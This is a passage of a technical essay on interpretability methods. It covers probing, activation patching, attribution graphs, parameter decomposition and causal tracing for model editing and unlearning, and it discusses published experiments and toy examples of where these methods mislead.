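A head can also have a role without passing the transfer test. S-inhibition head 8.6 in the IOI circuit steers the name movers away from the repeated name. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched its output into sentences about three other people, the logit difference between the two original names hardly changed, because the name movers can't copy names that the sentence doesn't contain. Failed transfer is good evidence that a head doesn't carry an operation in portable form, but weak evidence that the head plays no part in it.

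### Readable information that the model does not use

Researchers call a classifier that reads a property from a model's activations a probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the information and measuring what happens. They tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides:

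1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from the activations.
3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Measure how well the model still predicts words.

The control experiment removed the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted 94% of words correctly, a figure this high because the model could see the words it was predicting in this test.

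| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (broad) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
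| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal harmed performance.

The random control weakens the first row's support for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations are important for word prediction. Random removal did nearly as much damage, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and removing any 738 of them leaves very little. The result for parts of speech is much more convincing.

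Calling a property "unused" also requires saying where in the model and for which task. Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries just before the model predicted the word, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing this information lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

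Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, a task in which the relevant information is known exactly. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure, but removing the directions for either property had little effect. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by about 97 points, compared with 1 point for blocking attention to a random position.

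The model didn't need the depth and distance directions in the residual stream. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the head's queries and keys, they found that these directions help determine where the head attends.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The learned features most closely aligned with the probe's weights often did not affect the model's answers. Ablating features chosen by both alignment and activation changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as ablating features chosen by alignment alone.

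### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is

2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3).

On an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Only unit 3 carries the input to the output.

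Patching the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 from the second run into the first raises both units by 2, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the right answer, even though the patch doesn't change unit 3. The patch uses the variation in unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, to activate unit 2, which does affect the output but has the same value for every input. Makelov and colleagues call unit 2 a dormant pathway. Patching the whole of units 1 and 2 instead gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

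They looked for the same effect in the IOI task using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. The direction was meant to represent whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after it. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. At 100%, the model has no preference between the names.

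| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of the direction that later components read | 14% | 128% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a route for the information rather than revealed the one the model uses. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

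Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this reading in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They got similar measurements, with patches changing the model's answer as intended 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything in the MLP, so they see no false finding to explain. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the size of the shift matters more than how often the answer changes, because three components with an effect of nearly 50% each could together change the answer.

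Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is clearly the right direction, but part of it lies in the space that doesn't affect the output. When they removed that part, patching from 5 into 1 raised the output only to 1.8. This result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than the original. Restoring its original length makes the patch give 5 again, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, and the case for an illusion depends on the results from GPT-2.

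The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a mechanism. A network that copies x could be described as computing x − x + x, with two routes that normally cancel. Under that description, a patch that separates these routes reveals something real about the network, so Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of description is arbitrary in their toy network, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a cancelling pair as part of its normal operation.

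Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP's activation would have to contribute about −55%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. The usual objective for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one small Qwen model, a direction trained this way had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When they changed the objective to target the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend using the effect of patching the whole activation as the reference. By that standard, even the effect of the direction in GPT-2's residual stream is somewhat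 inflated, at 141% compared with 124% for the whole activation, so a large patching effect can't be the main evidence for the direction's role.

### A path shared with normalisation

Removing a component can also remove something it shares with the rest of the network. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, found a large effect of this kind in convolutional networks, where each layer combines information from nearby positions. The networks labelled each position on a chromosome by which of two populations it came from. Some blocks of layers let the networks combine information over longer distances, and Tian measured the contribution of these blocks in two ways.

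| Data | Accuracy lost when blocks are removed after training | Accuracy lost when the network is trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated chromosomes | 35.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Real human chromosomes | 29.2 points | 1.8 points |

Ablating the blocks gives estimates of their importance 8.3 and 16.1 times as large as retraining without them does. This is because these networks normalised their activations using statistics from the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of the entire input, whatever distance the blocks covered. Long stretches of these chromosomes had the same label, so the summary supplied most of the context needed. Each block contained its own normalisation layers, so removing it also removed part of the route that carried the summary. A network trained without the blocks learned to get the summary through its remaining layers.

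A network retrained without a component can adapt in other ways too, so Tian repeated the comparison and changed only the normalisation. With statistics taken separately at each position, ablation lowered performance by 43.7 points and retraining without the blocks lowered it by 37.4, a ratio of 1.2. With statistics from the whole sequence, the drops were 41.0 and 4.5 points, a ratio of 9.1. This is strong evidence that the shared route causes most of the discrepancy between ablation and retraining. The trained network did depend on the blocks, but their long reach does not explain the whole drop under ablation.

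The result doesn't carry over directly to language models. Standard transformers normalise each token separately, so normalisation provides no such route between positions. It can still change the apparent importance of other components by rescaling the residual stream. In the IOI circuit, however, rescaling explains only a small part of the increase in the backup heads' effect after the name movers are removed. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, 81% of that increase remained.

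### Tests that support a role claim

Evidence for a component's role is stronger when the role correctly predicts what happens inside the network, not only at the output. For example, if the learned residual-stream direction in GPT-2 carries the position of the correct name from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, then the S-inhibition heads should write along it and the name movers' attention should respond to it. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads do write along it. They also calculated, without training on the model's answers, the direction that most strongly changes which name the name movers attend to. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along the calculated direction lowered the logit difference by 112%, less than patching the whole activation did. The learned direction's inflated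 effect therefore doesn't undermine the case for its role.

Controls should test the rival explanation. Huang compared the five heads that mattered most for copying with 1,000 random sets and with random sets from the same layers. Removing the five heads did more damage than removing either kind of random set (p = 0.001 for both). This rules out the explanation that removing any five heads would do as much harm, but the heads could still matter because they serve many tasks. Neither comparison would have exposed the problem with Qwen's clock head, which became clear only when Quirke patched between prompts that asked for the same operation.

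A claim about a component's role should also hold on inputs that weren't used to find the component. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. Wu and colleagues criticise a separate experiment by the same team, which trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts, because such a direction may only insert one answer. Moving a representation into a new context is a stricter test, which requires predicting the exact answer that should result. The evidence on Qwen's head 0.0 supports the modest claim that the model needs the head's output while processing clock questions and that this output carries information about the whole prompt.

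## What attribution graphs and learned components report

The experiments so far have tested one component, or one chosen set of components, at a time. An attribution graph covers many at once, mapping how learned features contribute to one another and to the output for a single prompt. Because each feature has a label and each connection has a size, readers may try to infer both role and importance from the graph.

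The best-known version of attribution graphs comes from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which presents graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) later worked together to replicate and extend this work.

### Building a graph

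MLPs make it hard to trace one feature's effect on another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature found by a sparse autoencoder typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They instead use a transcoder, an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features.

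Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders whose features take their input from the residual stream at a single layer but help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. When they replaced all the model's MLPs with this transcoder, the resulting replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it.

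To explain a particular output, they need a closer match. For each prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features, plus an error term that makes up the difference from the MLP's real output on this prompt.
2. Fix every head's attention pattern at its values on this prompt.
3. Fix the numbers by which the model divides when it rescales the residual stream.

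On this prompt, the local replacement model's output matches the original's exactly. Fixing these values also makes the effect of one feature on the input of another linear, so a single number can describe it:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight covers every route from feature s to feature t that passes through no other feature, including routes through attention heads. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 1.5, the edge is 3, meaning that s supplies 3 units of t's input. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total exceeds a threshold.

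The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the output logits and the error terms. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't explain where the errors come from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

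A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, after every edge is replaced with its absolute value and the edges into each node are scaled to sum to 1.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote sports in general. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" through basketball features, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

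### What the labels and edges say about role

Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. None of this requires an ablation, so a label is a claim only about the feature's role. Ameisen and colleagues report many labelling mistakes even in addition, where they could check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For example, they labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect worse errors for features related to refusal, which they can't check this way.

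Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. A label such as "say 'during'" therefore covers several features with narrower roles.

The roles in an attribution graph describe the transcoder's features, and the original model may divide the work differently. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read but hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. If the original model contains that chain, the simpler graph misdescribes the mechanism.

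### A large edge with a small total effect

An edge measures a direct effect, which is how much zeroing the source would lower the target's input if all other features stayed fixed. Influence also counts indirect paths but ignores their signs. Both measures can therefore differ greatly from the total effect of removing a feature.

Suppose three features contribute to the logit of the correct answer:

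| Feature | Activation | Weight to the logit | Edge to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 1.5 | +3.0 |
| T | 2 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| R | 3 | 1.4 | +4.2 |

T gets all its input from S. The logit is 3.0 − 2.8 + 4.2 = 4.4. Zeroing S also switches T off, which leaves a logit of 4.2, so the total effect of S is only 0.2. Zeroing R lowers the logit by 4.2.

The absolute sizes of the three edges add up to 10, so S has a direct influence of 0.30 and a further 0.28 through T, for a total of 0.58, while R has 0.42. S ranks above R although removing R does 21 times as much damage. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. This would give S 0.42 and R 0.58, which ranks them correctly but still estimates the effects poorly.

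The signed edges contain the right answer here, and a researcher could find it by adding the two routes from S. This would fail if the compensating feature were inactive. If T were replaced by a feature U that receives −4 from S and +2.9 from other features, U's input would be −1.1, so it would be off and the graph would omit it. Zeroing S would raise U's input to 2.9 and switch it on. With a weight of 1 to the logit, U would then replace all but 0.1 of what S supplied. The graph would show the edge of 3 from S but not U's ability to compensate for it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that inactive components could dampen the effect of an ablation in this way.

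### Testing graphs against the original models

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the effect of ablating it was 0.72. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edge or its activation did. These results are good evidence that influence helps identify the features that matter most, at least over short distances. The correlation uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graphs predict the direction of an effect correctly.

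Some of the agreement between the graphs and the experiments is close to automatic, because the experiments kept attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are therefore "nearly forced to be confirmed". If a graph shows that A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will almost certainly reduce B, so the informative results are the effects on C and on the output.

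They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more in later layers, especially in size. A claim about two features a few layers apart is therefore safer than one about a path through the whole network.

The individual case studies provide weaker evidence about importance. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activations, because setting them to zero did too little. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", they inhibited a feature that promotes "A" as the letter after next. Reversing its activation had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times its normal value had a clear effect. They also chose the range of layers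 that gave the largest effect. Such an experiment can confirm which way a feature pushes the output, but it doesn't measure how much the model depends on the feature at its normal strength.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one step. On average, 89.9% of the attribution at the first step came from features and other sources in the part of the model that processes the prompt's text, compared with 5.4% at the last step. Consistent with this, suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

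They also compared graphs with a way of choosing features that needs less compute. The model tends to draw objects such as stop signs in red even when the prompt asks for another colour. Over eight such prompts, it produced the requested colour 36.2% of the time, and 56.2% with its main red feature suppressed. Suppressing three more features chosen from a graph raised this to 82.1%. Choosing the three by how often they were active alongside the red feature gave 76.7%, which was not significantly lower. The difference in side effects was clearer, as suppressing the graph's choices destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the other choices. In this test, the graph helped find features specific to the problem, but it wasn't clearly better at finding features that affected the colour.

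### Attention, suppression and unexplained error

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. The usual explanation is that an induction head attends to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" the first time. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise shows the model copying the letter "B" from the correct option, but not how it recognised that option as correct.

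An attribution graph of the IOI circuit that holds attention fixed would have the same omission. It could show the name movers copying "Mary" but would attribute nothing to S-inhibition head 8.6, which steers their attention and ranks first in importance when measured by noising.

Standard attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even though an answer may depend on a feature being off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features, so an explanation of why the model answers a question has to include the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". Mazur and colleagues partly avoid the problem by explaining a feature's input before the threshold, which is possible even when the feature is off, although the sources of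 that input must still be active.

Mazur and colleagues tested one suppressing feature directly. It is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. They used 36 combinations of dog prompts and random seeds:

| Intervention | Images in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|
| Invert the suppressing feature | 0 of 36 |
| Suppress the dog features | 1 of 36 |
| Do both, at lower strengths | 13 of 36 |

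On its own, the suppressing feature has no measurable importance for whether a cat appears. It seems to matter once the dog features are weaker, much as a backup head matters once the name movers have been removed. Because the strengths also changed, Mazur and colleagues don't treat this as a fully controlled comparison.

Error nodes limit both kinds of claim. In Mazur and colleagues' pruned graphs for image features, error nodes supplied 30% of the target's input, and earlier features supplied 46%. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user writes a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

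### Components defined by ablation

A transcoder learns features that reproduce an MLP's output, but its training doesn't require that removing a feature have a sensible effect. Parameter decomposition makes removal part of the training objective. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits a network's weights into parts so that, on any input, as many parts as possible can be ablated without changing the output, and tests this on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) develops an adversarial version and applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

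The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction in the activations and writes a single direction. A second network examines the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a value g between 0 and 1 at every token. Bushnaq and colleagues call g "causal importance", but it is a prediction of how far one can ablate the subcomponent, whereas causal importance in the sense used so far is a measured change in behaviour. The value sets a lower limit on the subcomponent's strength, m:

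m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1

If a subcomponent's g is 1, it always stays fully on. If g is 0, its strength can be anything from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their g values together, penalising high values of g and any change in the model's output when the strengths vary within the limits set by g. The 2025 version chose the strengths at random within those limits. The adversarial version also searches for the strengths that change the output most.

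The search matters because parts can cancel. Suppose one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed the parts labeled unimportant all together would accept that label for both. Removing either alone changes the logit by 2, so the adversarial test marks both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues also want to rule out a decomposition that has a separate part for each training example and switches on only that part. Such a decomposition would reproduce every output while explaining nothing about the model, but it fails once the other parts can switch on too.

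The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model has 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are in use. On average, 205 have g above zero at a given token. Starting with more subcomponents didn't increase the number in use, whereas transcoders with more features used nearly all of them.

The value of g depends on context as well as on what a subcomponent does. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", an example from Christensen and Smith's *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a subcomponent may respond identically to both occurrences of "bank", although the second probably matters more for what follows. The original method predicted g from the activations at one position only, so Christensen and Smith added an attention step that lets it use the rest of the text. They also warn that when a decomposition covers only a few examples, its unused parts can acquire computation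 that the original model doesn't perform.

The 67-million-parameter decomposition only partly meets its own definition. Keeping just the subcomponents with g above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging ablation and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but not complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit random interference from circuits that ordinarily do almost nothing.

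### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponents to build attribution graphs. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched twice for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, once with adversarial ablations and once without.

| Search | Subcomponents kept | P("her"), strengths set to g | P("her"), adversarial ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
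| Without adversarial ablations | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversarial ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost". They are enough to produce the answer when the other subcomponents are off, but they can't suppress the pathways that would predict something else. A researcher who saw only the small graph could plausibly describe the two roles but would be badly wrong about what the prediction depends on.

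The two tests can disagree about the same ablation. In another prompt, the model must close an angle bracket and assigns the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant layer 1 attention outputs from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from the pruned graph, with every other subcomponent held at its value of g, leaves the probability at about 1, because the pruned graph no longer contains the competing pathways that made those outputs necessary.

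Even the adversarial graphs include components that matter for different reasons. In the bracket example, removing all but one of the last layer's attention-output subcomponents lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498, while removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent sets the typical size of later activations and does nothing sophisticated. It resembles unit C in the toy network C × min(1, A + B), where the output depends on C even though C carries no information about the input.

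### Why a graph does not explain the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the model's computation. An edge records how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them. The graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output or predict what would happen if an activation doubled.

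They calculate their edges from gradients:

edge = sensitivity of the target to the source × activation of the source × g of the source

The toy network shows how this can mislead. When x is 1, A + B is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A slight change in A doesn't change the output, so the sensitivity and the edge are both zero. The same is true of B, although the two units together determine the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar problem in attention heads that attend almost entirely to one token, where gradients underestimate the effect of an ablation. For this kind of reason, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* had stopped using gradients to decide which parts matter. The 2026 method also uses ablation to decide this, but its edges still depend on gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues plan to study the nonlinear functions themselves, but so far have only preliminary results.

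### Whether ablatability separates role from importance

A method that defines parts by whether they can be ablated merges functional role and causal importance when it chooses the parts. This can be an advantage. Suppose A and B in the toy network are in the same layer. One subcomponent can then read x and write to both units. Removing it stops the behaviour when x is 1, so the decomposition identifies the network's x-detector, which zeroing A or B separately would miss.

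If A and B are in different layers, as name mover 9.9 and backup head 11.2 are in GPT-2 small, no single subcomponent can cover both. Treat each unit as one subcomponent. With x at 1, the output stays at 1 under every permitted ablation only if

g of C = 1, and g of A + g of B ≥ 1

The method penalises the sum of gᵖ. With p = 0.3, which Bushnaq and colleagues used for single prompts, the penalty is 1 if A and B get values of 1 and 0, and about 1.6 if each gets 0.5. Training would therefore tend to mark one detector as fully important and the other as unimportant. The choice between them would be arbitrary, because they have exactly the same role. If B gets the 0, the formula for edges also removes B's contribution from the graph.

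Bushnaq and colleagues also measure subcomponent activation, which is how strongly a subcomponent responds to its input, whether or not the response affects the output. They note that a subcomponent can respond strongly and still have a low g because later parts of the model suppress its effect. In the toy network, subcomponent activation would be the same for A and B. A label based only on inputs where g is high describes where the subcomponent is needed, but the subcomponent may do the same thing on many other inputs.

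## Which notion targeted editing needs

Developers sometimes need to change one thing a model has learned, such as an outdated fact or a person's phone number, without retraining the whole model. A common approach is to find the layer that matters most when the model recalls the fact and edit the weights there. This assumes that a layer that is causally important for recalling a fact also stores it, and that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions, although where a fact is stored does seem to matter for erasing it permanently.

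### Causal tracing and ROME

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising for factual recall. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name to obscure the subject, then restores the clean activation at one token and layer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of this loss that the restored activation recovers, from 0 to 1. Restoring one MLP layer seldom recovers much, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. On average, the MLPs with the largest effects were in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

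The same team's editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats an MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value v = Wk is what the MLP writes to the residual stream in response. To make a model say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami rather than FC Barcelona, an editor does the following:

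1. Read k from a prompt about Messi.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Inter Miami".
3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v*, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

MEMIT, a successor, can spread the change over several layers and edit many facts at once. For one fact in one layer, its update is

Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ (C + kkᵀ)⁻¹

where C summarises the keys that the MLP receives on ordinary text. In the simplest case, where C is a multiple of the identity matrix, any key perpendicular to k still gets exactly the value it got before. Nothing in this procedure requires W to have held the old answer, because gradient descent looks for whatever value produces the new one.

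### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing effects predict where edits work. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

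Raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, scores 0.5.

ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but causal tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, including layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 still scored 99% on average. At that layer, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A regression over all the edits gave these results:

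| Predictor of the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The regression alone is weaker evidence than it looks. ROME averaged over 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's poor results, which left little for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more unexplained, yet adding the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2%.

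The partial exception was a goal called Fact Forcing, in which the edited model must give the correct answer even though the subject's name is noised. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance, compared with 1.5% in other experiments. Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is the goal most like causal tracing, which also involves recovering the correct answer from a noised name. An importance score seems to predict the effect of an edit only to the extent that the edit resembles the intervention used to compute the score.

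Causal tracing did help identify a good general region. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name, where tracing effects are large, than at other tokens.

### Later tests in other models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. They edited four neighbouring layers at a time, moved this window through each model, and compared edit success with tracing effects. The rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early and middle layers, but edits still worked in layers well beyond them.

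In Dream, the layers that causal tracing identified as important for recall were a poor guide to where the model could be edited. To check whether tracing had measured importance badly, Park and Jo also zeroed the MLPs and estimated their effects from gradients. Both measures had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream and at least 0.90 in LLaDA, so the three methods agreed about which layers were important for recall.

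The 0.98 for LLaDA is compatible with the GPT-J result because Park and Jo compared averages across layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing may find a region that is suitable for editing facts in general without showing which layer to edit for a particular fact. The average can also be misleading. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller model, the largest tracing effect was at the first token of the subject's name, but 62% of edits worked there, compared with 91% at the last token. Park and Jo therefore chose their layers by trying edits.

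*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. The weights are the same whatever the wording, so this is evidence against the assumption that a layer's causal importance shows where a fact is stored. As with any denoising, the restored activation may also carry an answer that earlier layers supplied.

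*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested edits on a version of Gemma 3 that processes images and text. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by causal tracing and 94.8% of the time in the last three layers. The traced layers had a clearer advantage on one of the two measures of generalisation, scoring 75.0 against 70.9.

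Researchers still use tracing to justify their choice of layers. *Moir* (2026) does so for six model configurations. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compares edits in eight candidate groups of layers on 1,000 facts. That comparison is much better evidence for the choice, because it measures how well edits work in each group.

### Editing where the fact was never stored

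Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong enough addition from one layer can override what other layers have added. They also mention a difficulty for this idea: later layers depend on receiving the right input, so swapping layers around badly damages a model.

The toy network C × min(1, A + B), where the detectors A and B copy the input x and C is always 1, shows that adding an answer can take fewer edits than removing one. To get an output of 1 when x is 0, an editor can just fix A at 1, even though zeroing A when x is 1 changes nothing. If the sum also included a unit that had always been 0, fixing that unit at 1 would work just as well, although it had never carried any information. But to get an output of 0 when x is 1 by editing only the detectors, the editor has to change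 both A and B.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this with knowledge whose location they had chosen themselves. Unlearning means making a trained model forget something while it keeps the rest. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on 90% of the questions.
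2. Choose 10% of the model's value vectors at random (a value vector is what one MLP neuron writes to the residual stream). Train the model on the remaining questions, changing only these vectors.
3. Make the model forget those remaining questions, changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Knowing the true location gave no measurable advantage. With one unlearning method in Llama-3.1-8B, the score for forgetting the target while keeping the rest was 0.619 in the true region and 0.625 in the random one. Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning methods in both models on two measures, and none of the 16 differences was statistically significant (every p-value above 0.3). They also found that, in models trained in the ordinary way, three published ways of locating knowledge all did worse on this score than choosing value vectors at random.

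A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited component stored the fact. To confirm where a fact is stored by editing, a researcher would at least have to show that the same edit fails elsewhere.

### Four questions for an editor

"Where should I edit?" combines several questions, and causal importance measured in the intact model answers none of them fully.

| Question | What helps to answer it |
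|---|---|
| Where can a change produce the new behaviour? | Trial edits at several sites |
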